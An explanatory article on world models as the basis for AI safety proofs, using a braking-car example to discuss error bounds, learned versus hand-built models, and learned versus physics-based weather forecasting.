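# Learned neural world models and interpretable formal models as bases for safety proofs

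## What a safety proof needs from a model of the world

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it with at most a stated probability. Engineers use such proofs for aircraft controllers and cryptographic protocols, and since about 2023 a group of AI researchers has been advocating them for AI systems that act on the physical world. A proof about a car or a power grid is a proof about a description of it, usually called a world model, and its conclusion applies to the real car or grid only as far as the description is accurate. A world model can be a neural network fitted to data, a page of equations that an engineer can read, or something in between.

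*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, splits a safety proof into three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's surroundings respond to its actions. The *specification* states precisely which behaviours are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or reports that it cannot prove this.

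Some claims need no world model. "This program halts within a second" is a claim about a program's outputs, and a verifier can check it by examining the program. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), accepts that specifications of this sort can express useful properties, such as robustness to doctored inputs, but not "any physical kind of safety". Skalse, in the post that introduced *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, distinguishes the relation between inputs and outputs from the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a verifier could examine a car's controller to show that its output is a full braking command whenever its sensor reports an obstacle within 60 m, but whether the car then hits the obstacle depends on tyres, asphalt and speed, which are not part of the program.

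Critics of the approach use the same distinction. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes objections from Andrew Dickson, who cites the Perseverance Mars lander. The guarantee covered the onboard software running as designed, and nobody proved anything about the physical process of landing. Both sides agree that a proof about outcomes needs a model of the physics, but they disagree about whether anyone can build one good enough.

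"World model" has a second use. In machine learning it often means an internal representation that a system learns in order to predict and plan. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) starts from this sense. In a safety proof, the model is external to the system under test, as Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, pointed out in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. The interviewer asked whether a model built with the help of AI might share the mistakes of the AI it is supposed to check. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber expected some overlap, since both would draw on the same body of human knowledge, but he relied on the external model having a different form that people can audit.

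### The braking car

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. The controller brakes at once, slowing the car by 5 m/s every second. The car stops after 4 seconds and 40 m, 20 m short of the obstacle. This calculation needs only school physics, and written out in full it is a small but complete safety proof.

The *state* of a model is the set of quantities that suffices, together with the system's actions, to work out what happens next. Here two numbers are enough: the gap *d* to the obstacle in metres and the speed *v* in metres per second. The *dynamics model* is the part of the world model that gives the next state from the present state and action. The action is the deceleration *a* that the controller commands, and for a time step of 0.1 seconds the dynamics are:

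- next *v* = *v* − 0.1*a*
- next *d* = *d* − 0.1*v* + 0.005*a*

Once *v* reaches zero, nothing changes any more. The specification is that *d* > 0 at every step. The system is a controller that always chooses *a* = 5. The proof takes three lines:

1. At the start, *d* − *v*²/10 = 60 − 40 = 20.
2. With *a* = 5, a step leaves *d* − *v*²/10 unchanged: put the two formulas into it and the extra terms cancel.
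3. So *d* = 20 + *v*²/10 at every step, which is never less than 20.

The cancellation works for a step of any length, so the system also stays safe between steps. The proof depends on the quantity *d* − *v*²/10, which takes a little thought to find but only a line of algebra to check. Verifiers exploit this difference in effort. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. An untrusted program, even an AI system, may look for the certificate, because a small trusted program can check it. Where no such proof is available, Skalse's post allows weaker ones: a proof that failure has at most a certain probability, or that the system will converge towards satisfying the specification as it gets more data or computation.

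Every line above would still be valid on ice, even though the car would hit the obstacle. One reader of the paper worried more generally that a guarantee that relies on a world model is of little use if nobody knows what happens when the world differs from the model. The reader wondered whether "world model" might just mean the list of assumptions behind a proof, such as learning theory's assumption that training and test data come from the same source. Skalse replied that one could call that a world model, but that useful specifications need much more, namely a description that to some extent covers the physics of the system's environment.

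People disagree about how much of the environment the model must include. The car's state leaves out the weather, the driver and the rest of the traffic. In the online discussion of the paper, a sceptic argued that leaving so much out will not work for many safety claims, because the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything, so predicting them is as hard as predicting the world. A defender replied that engineers already prove that a bridge withstands an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate, and that a cryptographic protocol is secure without modelling its users. These examples support the approach for claims with a natural boundary, such as "the car stops before the obstacle", but give less support for claims about harm to people in general. Ammann herself said that the framework is not a way to get a verifiably safe chatbot.

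### Reachable sets and over-approximation

The proof above covered only one starting state. Speedometers have some error in practice, so suppose the starting speed is anywhere between 19 and 21 m/s. The *reachable set* is the set of all states the modelled system can get to from the given starting states. For the car, it is a thin curved band in which *d* − *v*²/10 lies between 15.9 and 23.9, and the car comes to rest between 15.9 m and 23.9 m from the obstacle. If no state in the reachable set breaks the specification, the system is safe relative to the model.

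Exact reachable sets are rarely this easy to compute, so verifiers tend to use a *sound over-approximation*, a set or model that contains every behaviour of the original and possibly more. A crude one for the car is the rectangle of all states with a gap between 15.9 and 60 m and a speed between 0 and 21 m/s. It includes states the car can never be in, such as 16 m from the obstacle at full speed. The rectangle is still enough to prove the specification *d* > 0, since every point in it satisfies that condition. But suppose the specification also requires the car to be slower than 10 m/s whenever the gap is under 20 m. The modelled car meets this requirement (at a gap of 20 m its speed is at most about 6.4 m/s), but some points in the rectangle do not, so a verifier that uses the rectangle has to report failure. A verifier that uses a sound over-approximation therefore never certifies an unsafe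 system, but it sometimes rejects a safe one.

The same idea applies to the model as well as to the set. Instead of assuming that braking is exactly 5 m/s², a model can let the deceleration vary from moment to moment within a range, so that it covers every real car whose brakes stay in that range. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* bases much of its defence on this approach. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and a guarantee depends on accuracy rather than exactness. This is a fair answer to the complaint that no model is perfect, but a sound model can still be useless. Ammann's own example is a screening model for toxic molecules that classifies every molecule as uncertain, so nobody may synthesise anything.

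### Black-box, grey-box and interpretable models

The kinds of model used in safety proofs differ in what their parts mean and in who can dispute those parts.

Suppose a team records ten thousand stops and trains a neural network on them to predict the next gap and speed from the current gap, speed and brake command. This network is a *black-box model*. The team chose what its inputs and outputs mean, but nobody assigned meanings to the thousands of weights in between. If it predicts that the car stops in 38 m, a tyre engineer cannot point to a weight that represents grip and say that it is too high. A critic can instead compare the predictions with new stops, or object that the training data include no stops in the rain.

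Some networks learn their own state from camera images, as a long list of unnamed numbers. The state then has no variable *d*, so a specification about *d* has nothing to refer to. The sceptic in the discussion of the paper asked how one could define harm at all in terms of a model that nobody can interpret. Another participant proposed training the network to predict directly the variables that the definition of harm uses. This makes it possible to write the specification, but the same participant conceded that it does little for trust without some theoretical guarantee about the learning.

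A *grey-box model* is a physical model with some terms learned from data. For the car, one might keep both equations and replace *a* by *a* + *r*, where *r* is a small network that depends on the speed and corrects for what the plain formula misses. Everything outside *r* keeps its meaning. An engineer cannot read the inside of *r* but can question its size. A correction of −3 m/s², for example, would mean that the car has lost more than half its braking, which would need an explanation. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot comes close to being a real example. It learned entirely in a simulated arena fitted to data, and the hard part to simulate was the soft rubber of the bat meeting the ball. Its designers represented the contact with three extra springs whose behaviour they learned. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but *In response to critiques of Guaranteed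 Safe AI* acknowledges that it had no certified error bound.

The two equations for the car are an *interpretable formal model*, meaning a model written in equations, rules or code whose variables and assumptions a domain expert can read and dispute. On a level road, for example, the number 5 requires a coefficient of friction between tyre and road of about 0.51, and somebody who knows the road may say that it offers less when wet. Others may object that brakes take time to act, that the road slopes, or that the obstacle might move. They can raise these objections without the training data or a test drive, though they may all overlook the one assumption that is false.

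### Six levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models from 0 to 5. The descriptions of several levels mention probabilistic causal models, which state which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities. These models therefore cover what happens when someone changes a variable, as well as what tends to occur together. Zou uses visibility to show why this is needed. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but an engineer has to know how worsening visibility affects safety. The last column of the table applies the levels to the braking car, an example that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does not use.

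| Level | What serves as the world model | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on recorded drives and released after road tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The network fitted to ten thousand stops |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models that humans have made | A system that proposes many braking models, with the standard friction formula prominent among them |
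| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that domain experts have fully audited | The two equations with a stated distribution for grip, after brake engineers have gone through them |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A bound on braking that someone has derived from the physics of rubber and road |
| 5 | No model; the guarantee holds in every possible world | Nothing about stopping, since some possible roads have no grip |

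Ammann's interview on The Cognitive Revolution gives the clearest indication of which levels are good enough for a guarantee. She listed three "shades" of acceptable model: one learned largely from data but constrained to agree with the best scientific theories, one in mathematical form whose components experts can inspect one at a time, and, for simple enough settings, a sound abstraction of known physics. These correspond closely to levels 2, 3 and 4. She contrasted all three with a black box, saying that one has "very little to say" about how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Level 1 therefore seems not to be good enough, although it might still qualify given the remark about theoretical guarantees for learned models. Dalrymple is stricter in the ARIA thesis, which requires teams of humans to audit the models and so needs at least level 3.

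Level 4 is mostly an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound abstractions of physical laws are still challenging to construct, and Ammann thought they might be feasible for hardware components. She also stressed that one model may mix levels. In a model of a car and its surroundings, the brake actuator might be at level 4, the tyres at level 3 and nearby pedestrians at level 2, with wider margins of uncertainty for the parts that people understand less well.

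### Three demands on a model

The levels rank models mostly by where they come from and who has checked them. A proof has requirements that don't correspond to those levels, and a model can meet one requirement but not another.

An algorithm has to be able to analyse the model. For the car, a line of algebra is enough. A detailed simulation of a tyre may be readable and still too complex for any verifier to analyse, because a verifier has to cover all starting states, while each run of the simulation covers only one. For this reason, the sceptic quoted above doubted that anyone could prove much about a detailed world model that takes a lot of computation even to run. A small neural network may be easier to analyse than a large, transparent simulator.

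The model's error must have a known bound in the region where the system will operate. That bound has to come from measurements or some further argument about the world, because the equations alone can't supply it. It also has to hold on the roads where the car will drive, which may not be the roads where the team collected its data. Both *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and Skalse's post add a monitor that compares observations with the model while the system runs and hands control to a cautious backup when the two don't match. For the car, the monitor would have to detect weak braking while there is still room to respond.

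Finally, people who did not build the model must be able to examine its assumptions. Zou finds that current learned world models tend to fall short here because operating assumptions, bounds on uncertainty and safety constraints often remain outside the model. This requirement is weaker than requiring that people can read the model itself. The team with the ten thousand stops could publish the speeds, road surfaces and weather in its data, along with a test for whether a new stop falls outside them. An outsider could dispute all of that without understanding the model's weights.

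## How much model error a proof can absorb

The proof for the braking car assumed a deceleration of exactly 5 m/s², but no real car brakes at exactly that rate. Suppose the true deceleration varies but never falls below some value *m*. Then *d* − *v*²/(2*m*) never decreases while the car is moving. At the start it equals 60 − 200/*m*, which is positive whenever *m* is above 3.33. So the car stops short of the obstacle as long as its deceleration stays above 3.33 m/s². The model's figure of 5 m/s² can be too high by up to 1.67 m/s², or too low by any amount, without changing this conclusion.

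If the car braked at a steady 3 m/s², it would need 66.7 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s (about 23 km/h). The safety claim therefore combines the theorem that every car whose deceleration stays above 3.33 m/s² stops in time with the premise that this car's deceleration stays above that value on this road.

### How errors grow from step to step

The effect of a model error on the outcome is easy to see with the car. For other systems, a general bound uses two numbers. The *one-step error* *e* is the largest distance between the model's next state and the true next state over a stated region. A *Lipschitz constant* bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the true dynamics have a Lipschitz constant *L* of 1.05, two states 1 unit apart are at most 1.05 units apart one step later, given the same action.

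To predict many steps ahead, a program feeds the model's output back in as the next input, so each step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof of how large the error can grow. Let *E* be the distance between the predicted and the true state after some number of steps, with both starting from the same state and following the same actions.

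1. Apply the true dynamics to the predicted state. The result is within *e* of the model's next state, by the definition of *e*.
2. The same result is within *L* × *E* of the true next state, by the definition of *L*.
3. So the new distance is at most *e* + *L* × *E*.
4. Starting from zero and repeating this *T* times gives at most *e*(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*T*−1)), which equals *e*(*L*^*T* − 1)/(*L* − 1), or *Te* when *L* = 1.

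With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the bound is 1.0 for *L* = 1 and about 26 for *L* = 1.05. Reducing the bound to 1.0 with *L* = 1.05 would require a one-step error of about 0.0004. When *L* is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, and for *L* = 0.95 the bound never exceeds 0.2, however long the prediction.

The braking car has an *L* of about 1.05 for a step of 0.1 seconds, with the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. *L* is above 1 because a difference in speed becomes a difference in position. If the deceleration is wrong by *δ*, the one-step error is about 0.1*δ*. Applying the formula until the car stops proves safety for *δ* up to about 0.9 m/s², compared with 1.67 m/s² for the argument made specially for the car. The general bound loses nearly half the tolerance because it assumes that every error acts in the worst direction.

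*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) had already proved a version of the bound for systems with random outcomes. In that version, *L* can be the smaller of the system's constant and the model's. This is useful because nobody knows the system's constant exactly, while the model's can be calculated, at least for small networks. The paper also shows that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so improving it in general requires knowing more than *e* and *L*.

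Real prediction errors often grow more slowly than the bound allows. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026), which derives a similar bound for its own models, notes that the bound can be conservative because it ignores errors cancelling out. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, expect *L* to exceed 1 in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot touches things. They tested MoSim, a neural simulator with some rigid-body physics built in, on motions of a simulated walking humanoid. Its mean squared error was 0.69 after one step, 9.3 after 16, 17.5 after 100 and 20.4 after 200, so most of the growth came early. On the three other simulated bodies in the same comparison, its predictions became numerically unstable before step 200. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found exponential error growth for MoSim but much less growth for three other models. Measurements like these give reason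 to hope that the worst case is rare, but a proof can't use them as a bound.

Li and colleagues avoid the feedback loop by training a network to predict the state after *K* steps directly from the starting state and the whole list of actions. Errors then don't compound, but as they point out, the function the network has to learn gets harder as *K* grows. A proof would still need the network's largest error for every *K*, since the car must not hit the obstacle at any point.

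### Average error and largest error

Computing the bound requires the largest one-step error, but models are usually trained and tested on their average error. Li and colleagues describe the standard training objective as the mean squared one-step error over the recorded data.

Suppose the network fitted to ten thousand stops has an average deceleration error of 0.05 m/s², well below a tolerance of 1.67 m/s². Suppose also that its error is 4 m/s² on wet tram rails, where one stop in ten thousand happens. Those stops add only 0.0004 m/s² to the average, and a test of a thousand randomly chosen stops has about a 90% chance of including none of them. A car that relies on this model may still hit something the first time it brakes on wet rails.

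The problem gets worse when a program uses the model to choose actions. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) warns that a planner will exploit errors in learned dynamics. A planner looking for the fastest route will tend to prefer places where the model overestimates grip, because routes through them appear faster. The model's average error can then be far higher on the chosen routes than on the test data.

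Finite testing alone can't bound a model's error between test points, because a system could agree with the model at every test point and differ from it by any amount in between. A bound requires an assumption about the error between those points, usually that it has a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly it can change. The error at a new point is then at most the error at the nearest test point plus the constant times the distance to it. Adding a Lipschitz constant for the model to one for the unknown system gives a constant for the error.

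### How many samples a bound takes

With such a constant, we can calculate how much data a bound requires. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a grid of test points spaced 0.01 apart has 100 points along each axis. That makes 10⁴ points for two inputs and 10¹² for six. At a thousand measurements a second, measuring them all takes ten seconds for two inputs and about 32 years for six.

If each test point sits in the middle of its cell, every point on the square is within about 0.007 of a test point. If the error's Lipschitz constant is 2, the largest error anywhere on the square is at most about 0.014 above the largest error in the test.

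The car needs three axes, for gap, speed and brake command, so it requires a million points. Ten thousand recorded stops of about forty steps each provide 400,000 points, most of them from ordinary stops on ordinary roads. Adding axes for slope, tyre temperature and road wetness would bring the number of points required back to 10¹².

There are two ways to reduce the number of points needed. One is to make the model so accurate that its error hardly varies, which gives a small constant and allows wide gaps between points. The other is to require the error bound only near the data and keep the system in that region.

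### Planning close to the data

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) train a network on recorded transitions and define a *trusted domain*, the set of state-action pairs within a certain distance of a training point. Inside this domain, the model's error is at most the largest error on the training data plus the error's Lipschitz constant times the largest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest training point. Their planner considers only routes that stay inside the domain even if the model is wrong by this full amount.

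A program estimates the constant from a separate set of samples. It draws many pairs of points, calculates the slope of the error between the points in each pair, and records the steepest slope in each batch of pairs. It then fits a distribution with an upper limit to these maxima and uses that limit, plus a margin, as the constant. If the fit fails a statistical test, the program reports failure.

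A feedback rule stops the errors from accumulating. After every step, the controller observes where the system is and chooses an action that, according to the model, leads back to the planned route. The system then stays within a one-step error of the plan, however long the plan is. The rule needs at least as many independent controls as there are state variables. A robot arm meets this condition if a program sets the speed of each joint, but the braking car doesn't, because it has two state variables and only one brake.

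All the tests ran in simulation. The table gives the largest distance from the planned route in each set of runs. The tests covered 70 pairs of start and goal for the two-dimensional system, 100 pairs for the quadrotor and 25 runs for the arm. The last column is for an ordinary planner that used the same kind of feedback but ignored the trusted domain.

| System | Proven bound | Worst case with feedback | Worst case without feedback | Worst case for the ordinary planner |
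|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 20.9 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 0.04 | 153 |
| Arm with seven joints | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.14 | 1.27 |

In a further test, the arm had to move around a table, and the worst distance over 20 plans was 0.107, just inside the bound of 0.111. The two-dimensional system stayed within the bound with feedback but exceeded it by a factor of nearly a hundred without feedback. The quadrotor model has twelve inputs, so its nine million training points amount to fewer than four per axis. The bound was still useful because the estimated constant was only about 0.2.

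The guarantee assumes that the real system is deterministic and that the samples used to estimate the constant are drawn independently from the domain. Knuth and colleagues set the probability that each estimate is high enough at 97.5%. The guarantee needs three such estimates, two of them for the learned model, so it holds with a probability of about 93%. That figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

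The estimate of the constant is the weakest part. Sampled slopes can prove a lower bound on the true constant, but never an upper bound. If the error jumps on a strip of tram rails too narrow for any pair of samples to detect, the recorded maxima will look normal and the fit may well pass its test. The method therefore replaces the assumption that someone knows the constant with a more modest one, that the steepest slopes follow the pattern of the sampled slopes even where nobody has measured.

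Chou, Ozay and Berenson's follow-up no longer requires as many controls as state variables. Its controller brings the system back towards the plan over time instead of in one step, and its error bound is tighter near the data than far from it. If the model's error varies too quickly from place to place, the controller's correction is too weak to offset this variation and the guarantee fails. They tested the method on a simple car, a quadrotor and a deformable object with 22 state variables. They estimate the constants with the same statistical approach as before.

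In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute sound over-approximations of reachable sets for neural dynamics models with up to 72 dimensions, quickly enough to use while a robot is operating. These sets are sound for the learned model and an amount of uncertainty that the user supplies, so the user still has to find out whether that amount is large enough for the real robot.

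### A model that is only probably right

A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers the case where nobody can guarantee that a model's error always stays within a bound, but there is reason to think it rarely exceeds that bound. Suppose a verifier has proved that a system meets its specification for *n* steps relative to a model, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. Then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

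If *ε* is one in a million and *n* is a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 0.37. At ten steps a second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving. To keep the guarantee at 99% for that long, *ε* would have to be about one in a hundred million. The true probability may be much higher, since a wrong prediction often does no harm, but the proof can't rely on that.

The formula holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most *ε* given that the model has been right so far. If *ε* is only the overall chance of an error at each step, and errors at different steps may depend on each other in any way, the guarantee drops to 1 − *nε*, which is zero in this example.

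Testing could supply *ε*, but slowly. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur in fewer than one step in a hundred million, a team would need about three hundred million independent steps without an error, or almost a year of continuous driving. Successive steps on the same road are far from independent, so the team would need to drive even longer.

### Assumptions that can supply a bound

The grid and the trusted domain both assume smoothness, which suits a drone in open air better than a robot that picks things up. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists sharp discontinuities as one reason long predictions fail in tasks with a lot of contact. No finite Lipschitz constant holds across a discontinuity. The car has a similar problem at the edge of a patch of ice.

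A proof can rely on a sampling assumption, that future conditions will resemble those in the data, instead of a limit on what happens between data points. Conformal prediction, which sets error bars from a model's mistakes on held-out data, relies on this kind of assumption. Gaussian processes, which attach an error bar to each prediction, do too, but they also assume smoothness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example of how sampling assumptions can fail. A million safe miles in an autonomous car suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

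Physical law can bound a model's error without dense sampling. The relation between speed and distance holds on every road, so the only uncertain part of the car's model is its deceleration. Braking at 3.33 m/s² on a level road requires a coefficient of friction of about 0.34, and an engineer can check whether the road provides it. When the governing equation is known but hard to solve, it can also give a bound on the error of an approximate solution, based on how far that solution is from satisfying the equation.

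Hand-built models need assumptions about their error as much as learned ones do. Whoever writes the number 5 into a model has to justify a range around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to state assumptions, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

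## Building the model by hand or learning it: what each costs in accuracy

Anyone who writes a model by hand chooses its variables and the equations that connect them, whereas training leaves most of those choices to an algorithm and a large amount of data. The best-known argument for training is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

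The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, the same happened in Go, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped in the short term, but progress then levelled off until somebody tried the opposite approach.

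The essay doesn't discuss safety proofs, but it suggests an argument against basing them on hand-built models:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
2. General methods that use it, namely search and learning, eventually overtake methods with built-in human knowledge.
3. A hand-built model of a complex environment will therefore predict worse than a learned one.
4. A proof about the worse model will need such wide margins that the certified system is of little use, or people will ignore the proof and deploy something that performs better.

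More computing power helps hand-written equations too. Meteorologists have been solving the equations of the atmosphere on computers since the 1950s, and faster machines let them use finer grids and do more runs. Faster machines also let verifiers search for proofs more quickly and so handle larger models.

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton called the claim that general methods win an empirical observation about one period that need not apply to the next 70 years. He still held that a model of the physical world has to be learned, by acting and seeing what happens. But he also said that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, only finds a solution to the problems in the data, and that nothing in it makes that solution generalise well. This is a serious concession for a safety proof, because a car will meet roads that are not in its data.

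The standard of success in Sutton's examples also differs from that of a safety proof. A chess program that blunders in one game out of a thousand can still be the best in the world, but a car that blundered in one stop out of a thousand would have a terrible safety record.

### Learned and physical weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether learned models predict better than hand-built ones, because both kinds forecast the same atmosphere every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which solves equations for the atmosphere on a grid with about 9 km spacing and 137 vertical levels. Small errors in the starting state grow, so ECMWF also runs the model about 50 times from slightly different starting states to produce a set of forecasts called an *ensemble*.

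GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this to produce a single forecast. GenCast, which followed in December 2024, produces an ensemble of forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) describes GraphCast as about as accurate as a single forecast from the physics-based IFS while using negligible computing power, and GenCast as comparable to IFS forecasts in skill.

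ECMWF also runs its own learned system, AIFS, alongside the IFS. AIFS has produced operational single forecasts since February 2025 and ensembles since July 2025. It is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on the globe, and its grid is coarser than that of the IFS, at about 30 km with 13 levels. According to Kocsis and Baran, it is ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

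AIFS beats the IFS on many measures. *AIFS* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, found better scores throughout the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, although first-day forecasts were worse when compared with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports a gain of around one day for sunlight at the surface and wind at 100 m, so a six-day AIFS forecast of these is about as good as a five-day IFS forecast. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compared wave-height forecasts with buoy and satellite measurements and found that AIFS's error was about 10% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, again a gain of about a day.

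*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) found the ensemble version more skilful than the IFS ensemble for most surface variables. Its rain forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day range.

Kocsis and Baran, by contrast, found that the IFS forecast wind substantially better than the learned system at every range from one to fifteen days. They checked both operational ensembles against measurements at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. They then corrected both sets of forecasts statistically, using two methods. One fits four numbers to past forecasts and measurements, two to adjust the ensemble's average and two to adjust its spread. After correction the gap was much smaller and significant mainly at short ranges. Much of the learned system's disadvantage was therefore systematic error that a simple formula could remove. Its coarser 30 km grid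 probably accounts for some of it, since a grid that size smooths out hills and coasts that affect the wind at a station.

In ordinary conditions, learned models predict many weather variables better than the equations do, typically by about a day of lead time, and some variables worse. Unprecedented extremes are a separate problem because the training data contain none.

### What the scores reward

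Part of the learned models' lead may come from how researchers score forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes two unfair advantages. Learned models gain one when researchers test them on the same kind of weather data used in training, because physical models aren't designed to reproduce that particular estimate of the atmosphere. Learned models gain the other when the test uses the same error measure they were trained to minimise.

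*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison organised through the World Meteorological Organization, to which 11 institutions have contributed forecasts. The forecasts start on 122 dates in 2024, a year chosen to avoid overlap with many of the learned models' training data. The learned models' ten-day forecasts are highly accurate but unphysically smooth. Such models also tend to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and they omit some quantities that weather services need.

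Training on squared error causes the smoothness. Suppose a storm adds 20 m/s to the wind in town A and nothing in town B. A forecast that puts the storm in B is wrong by 20 m/s in both towns, so its squared errors add up to 800. A forecast that adds 10 m/s in each town is wrong by 10 m/s in both, so its squared errors add up to only 200, although it predicts no storm anywhere. A network that can't predict where the storm will go learns to forecast something in between.

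The same effect could be dangerous for the braking car. Suppose two equally common road surfaces look identical in the data, but the car brakes at 7 m/s² on one and 3 m/s² on the other. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 5 m/s², the figure used in the original proof. At that rate the car would stop 20 m short of the obstacle, but on the slippery surface the car hits it. A hand-built model that allows any deceleration between 3 and 7 m/s² has a larger average error, but a verifier using it would correctly refuse to certify the car.

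### What learned forecasts take from physics

AIFS depends on the IFS, the physical model that it often outperforms. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of learned forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, reports that AIFS was first trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018. ERA5, which was also used to train GraphCast, is a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model to fill in places and times without measurements. ECMWF then trained AIFS further on the analyses that its forecasters use as starting points for the IFS.

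AIFS also starts each forecast from an IFS analysis, so in its present form it depends on ECMWF's physical system for its starting state. Its inputs and outputs are physical quantities that meteorologists already used, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. A specification about wind speed can therefore refer directly to AIFS's output, even though nobody can interpret the network's weights.

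Weather forecasting differs from Sutton's chess and Go examples, where the later programs needed little more than the rules of the game. Learned weather models replace the equations that compute each state from the last, but equations still supply much of the data. Some forecasters now combine the two approaches by adjusting a physical model's large-scale winds towards a learned forecast, while the physical model computes the local detail. NeuralGCM combines them more closely by including learned terms inside a physical model.

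Neither kind of forecast comes with the error bound that a proof needs. An ensemble is only a sample of the possible outcomes, whereas a reachable set contains all of them. Sorting an ensemble of 50 forecasts creates 51 intervals, including the one below the lowest forecast and the one above the highest. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the observation is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals, so about 4% of observations fall outside the ensemble's range. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues remark that weather services need robust guarantees of quality, and that people may have taken some qualities of physical forecasts for granted without justification.

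### Where equations are still the standard

Structural engineers still design bridges mainly with equations. They calculate the force in each part from the loads and compare the stress with what the material can bear. For example, a steel rod with a cross-section of 10 cm² that carries 100 kilonewtons is under a stress of 100 newtons per square millimetre. A common structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 235, so the real force could be twice the calculated one without permanently deforming a rod made of it.

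Weather forecasters have decades of global data and can check every forecast within days. Bridge engineers have few collapses to learn from, and each new design differs from earlier ones. But their equations apply to bridges that nobody has built yet, and they can add extra steel to allow for much of the error in those equations. This margin makes a safety proof easier, because the proof can use a rough model as long as someone can justify the margin.

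### What a less accurate model costs

A wide margin can limit performance considerably. Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² on dry asphalt and 1 m/s² on ice. A model that doesn't distinguish the two surfaces has to assume 1 m/s² everywhere. The car must then stay below 11 m/s (39 km/h) to be sure of stopping within 60 m, although 24 m/s (86 km/h) would be safe on dry asphalt. If a competitor's network recognises ice from camera images and drives at the higher speed on most days, few people will want the certified car.

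A car whose hand-built model leaves out the road surface must always drive slowly enough to be safe on ice. An engineer could fix this by hand with a rule that assumes ice only when the road is colder than 5 °C. The car could then drive faster on most days, and anybody could read and dispute the rule. A neural network that detects ice might also allow higher speeds on cold, dry days, but certifying it would require a bound on how often it mistakes ice for asphalt.

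The last step of the argument from Sutton therefore holds only where the hand-built model leaves out an important distinction that nobody can easily add. Defenders of formal models respond to such cases in three main ways.

### Predicting only what the specification mentions

In the online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a defender said the world model need not predict as well as the AI system it is used to check, because it has to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for the actions the system might take. A sceptic objected that those variables can depend on almost anything.

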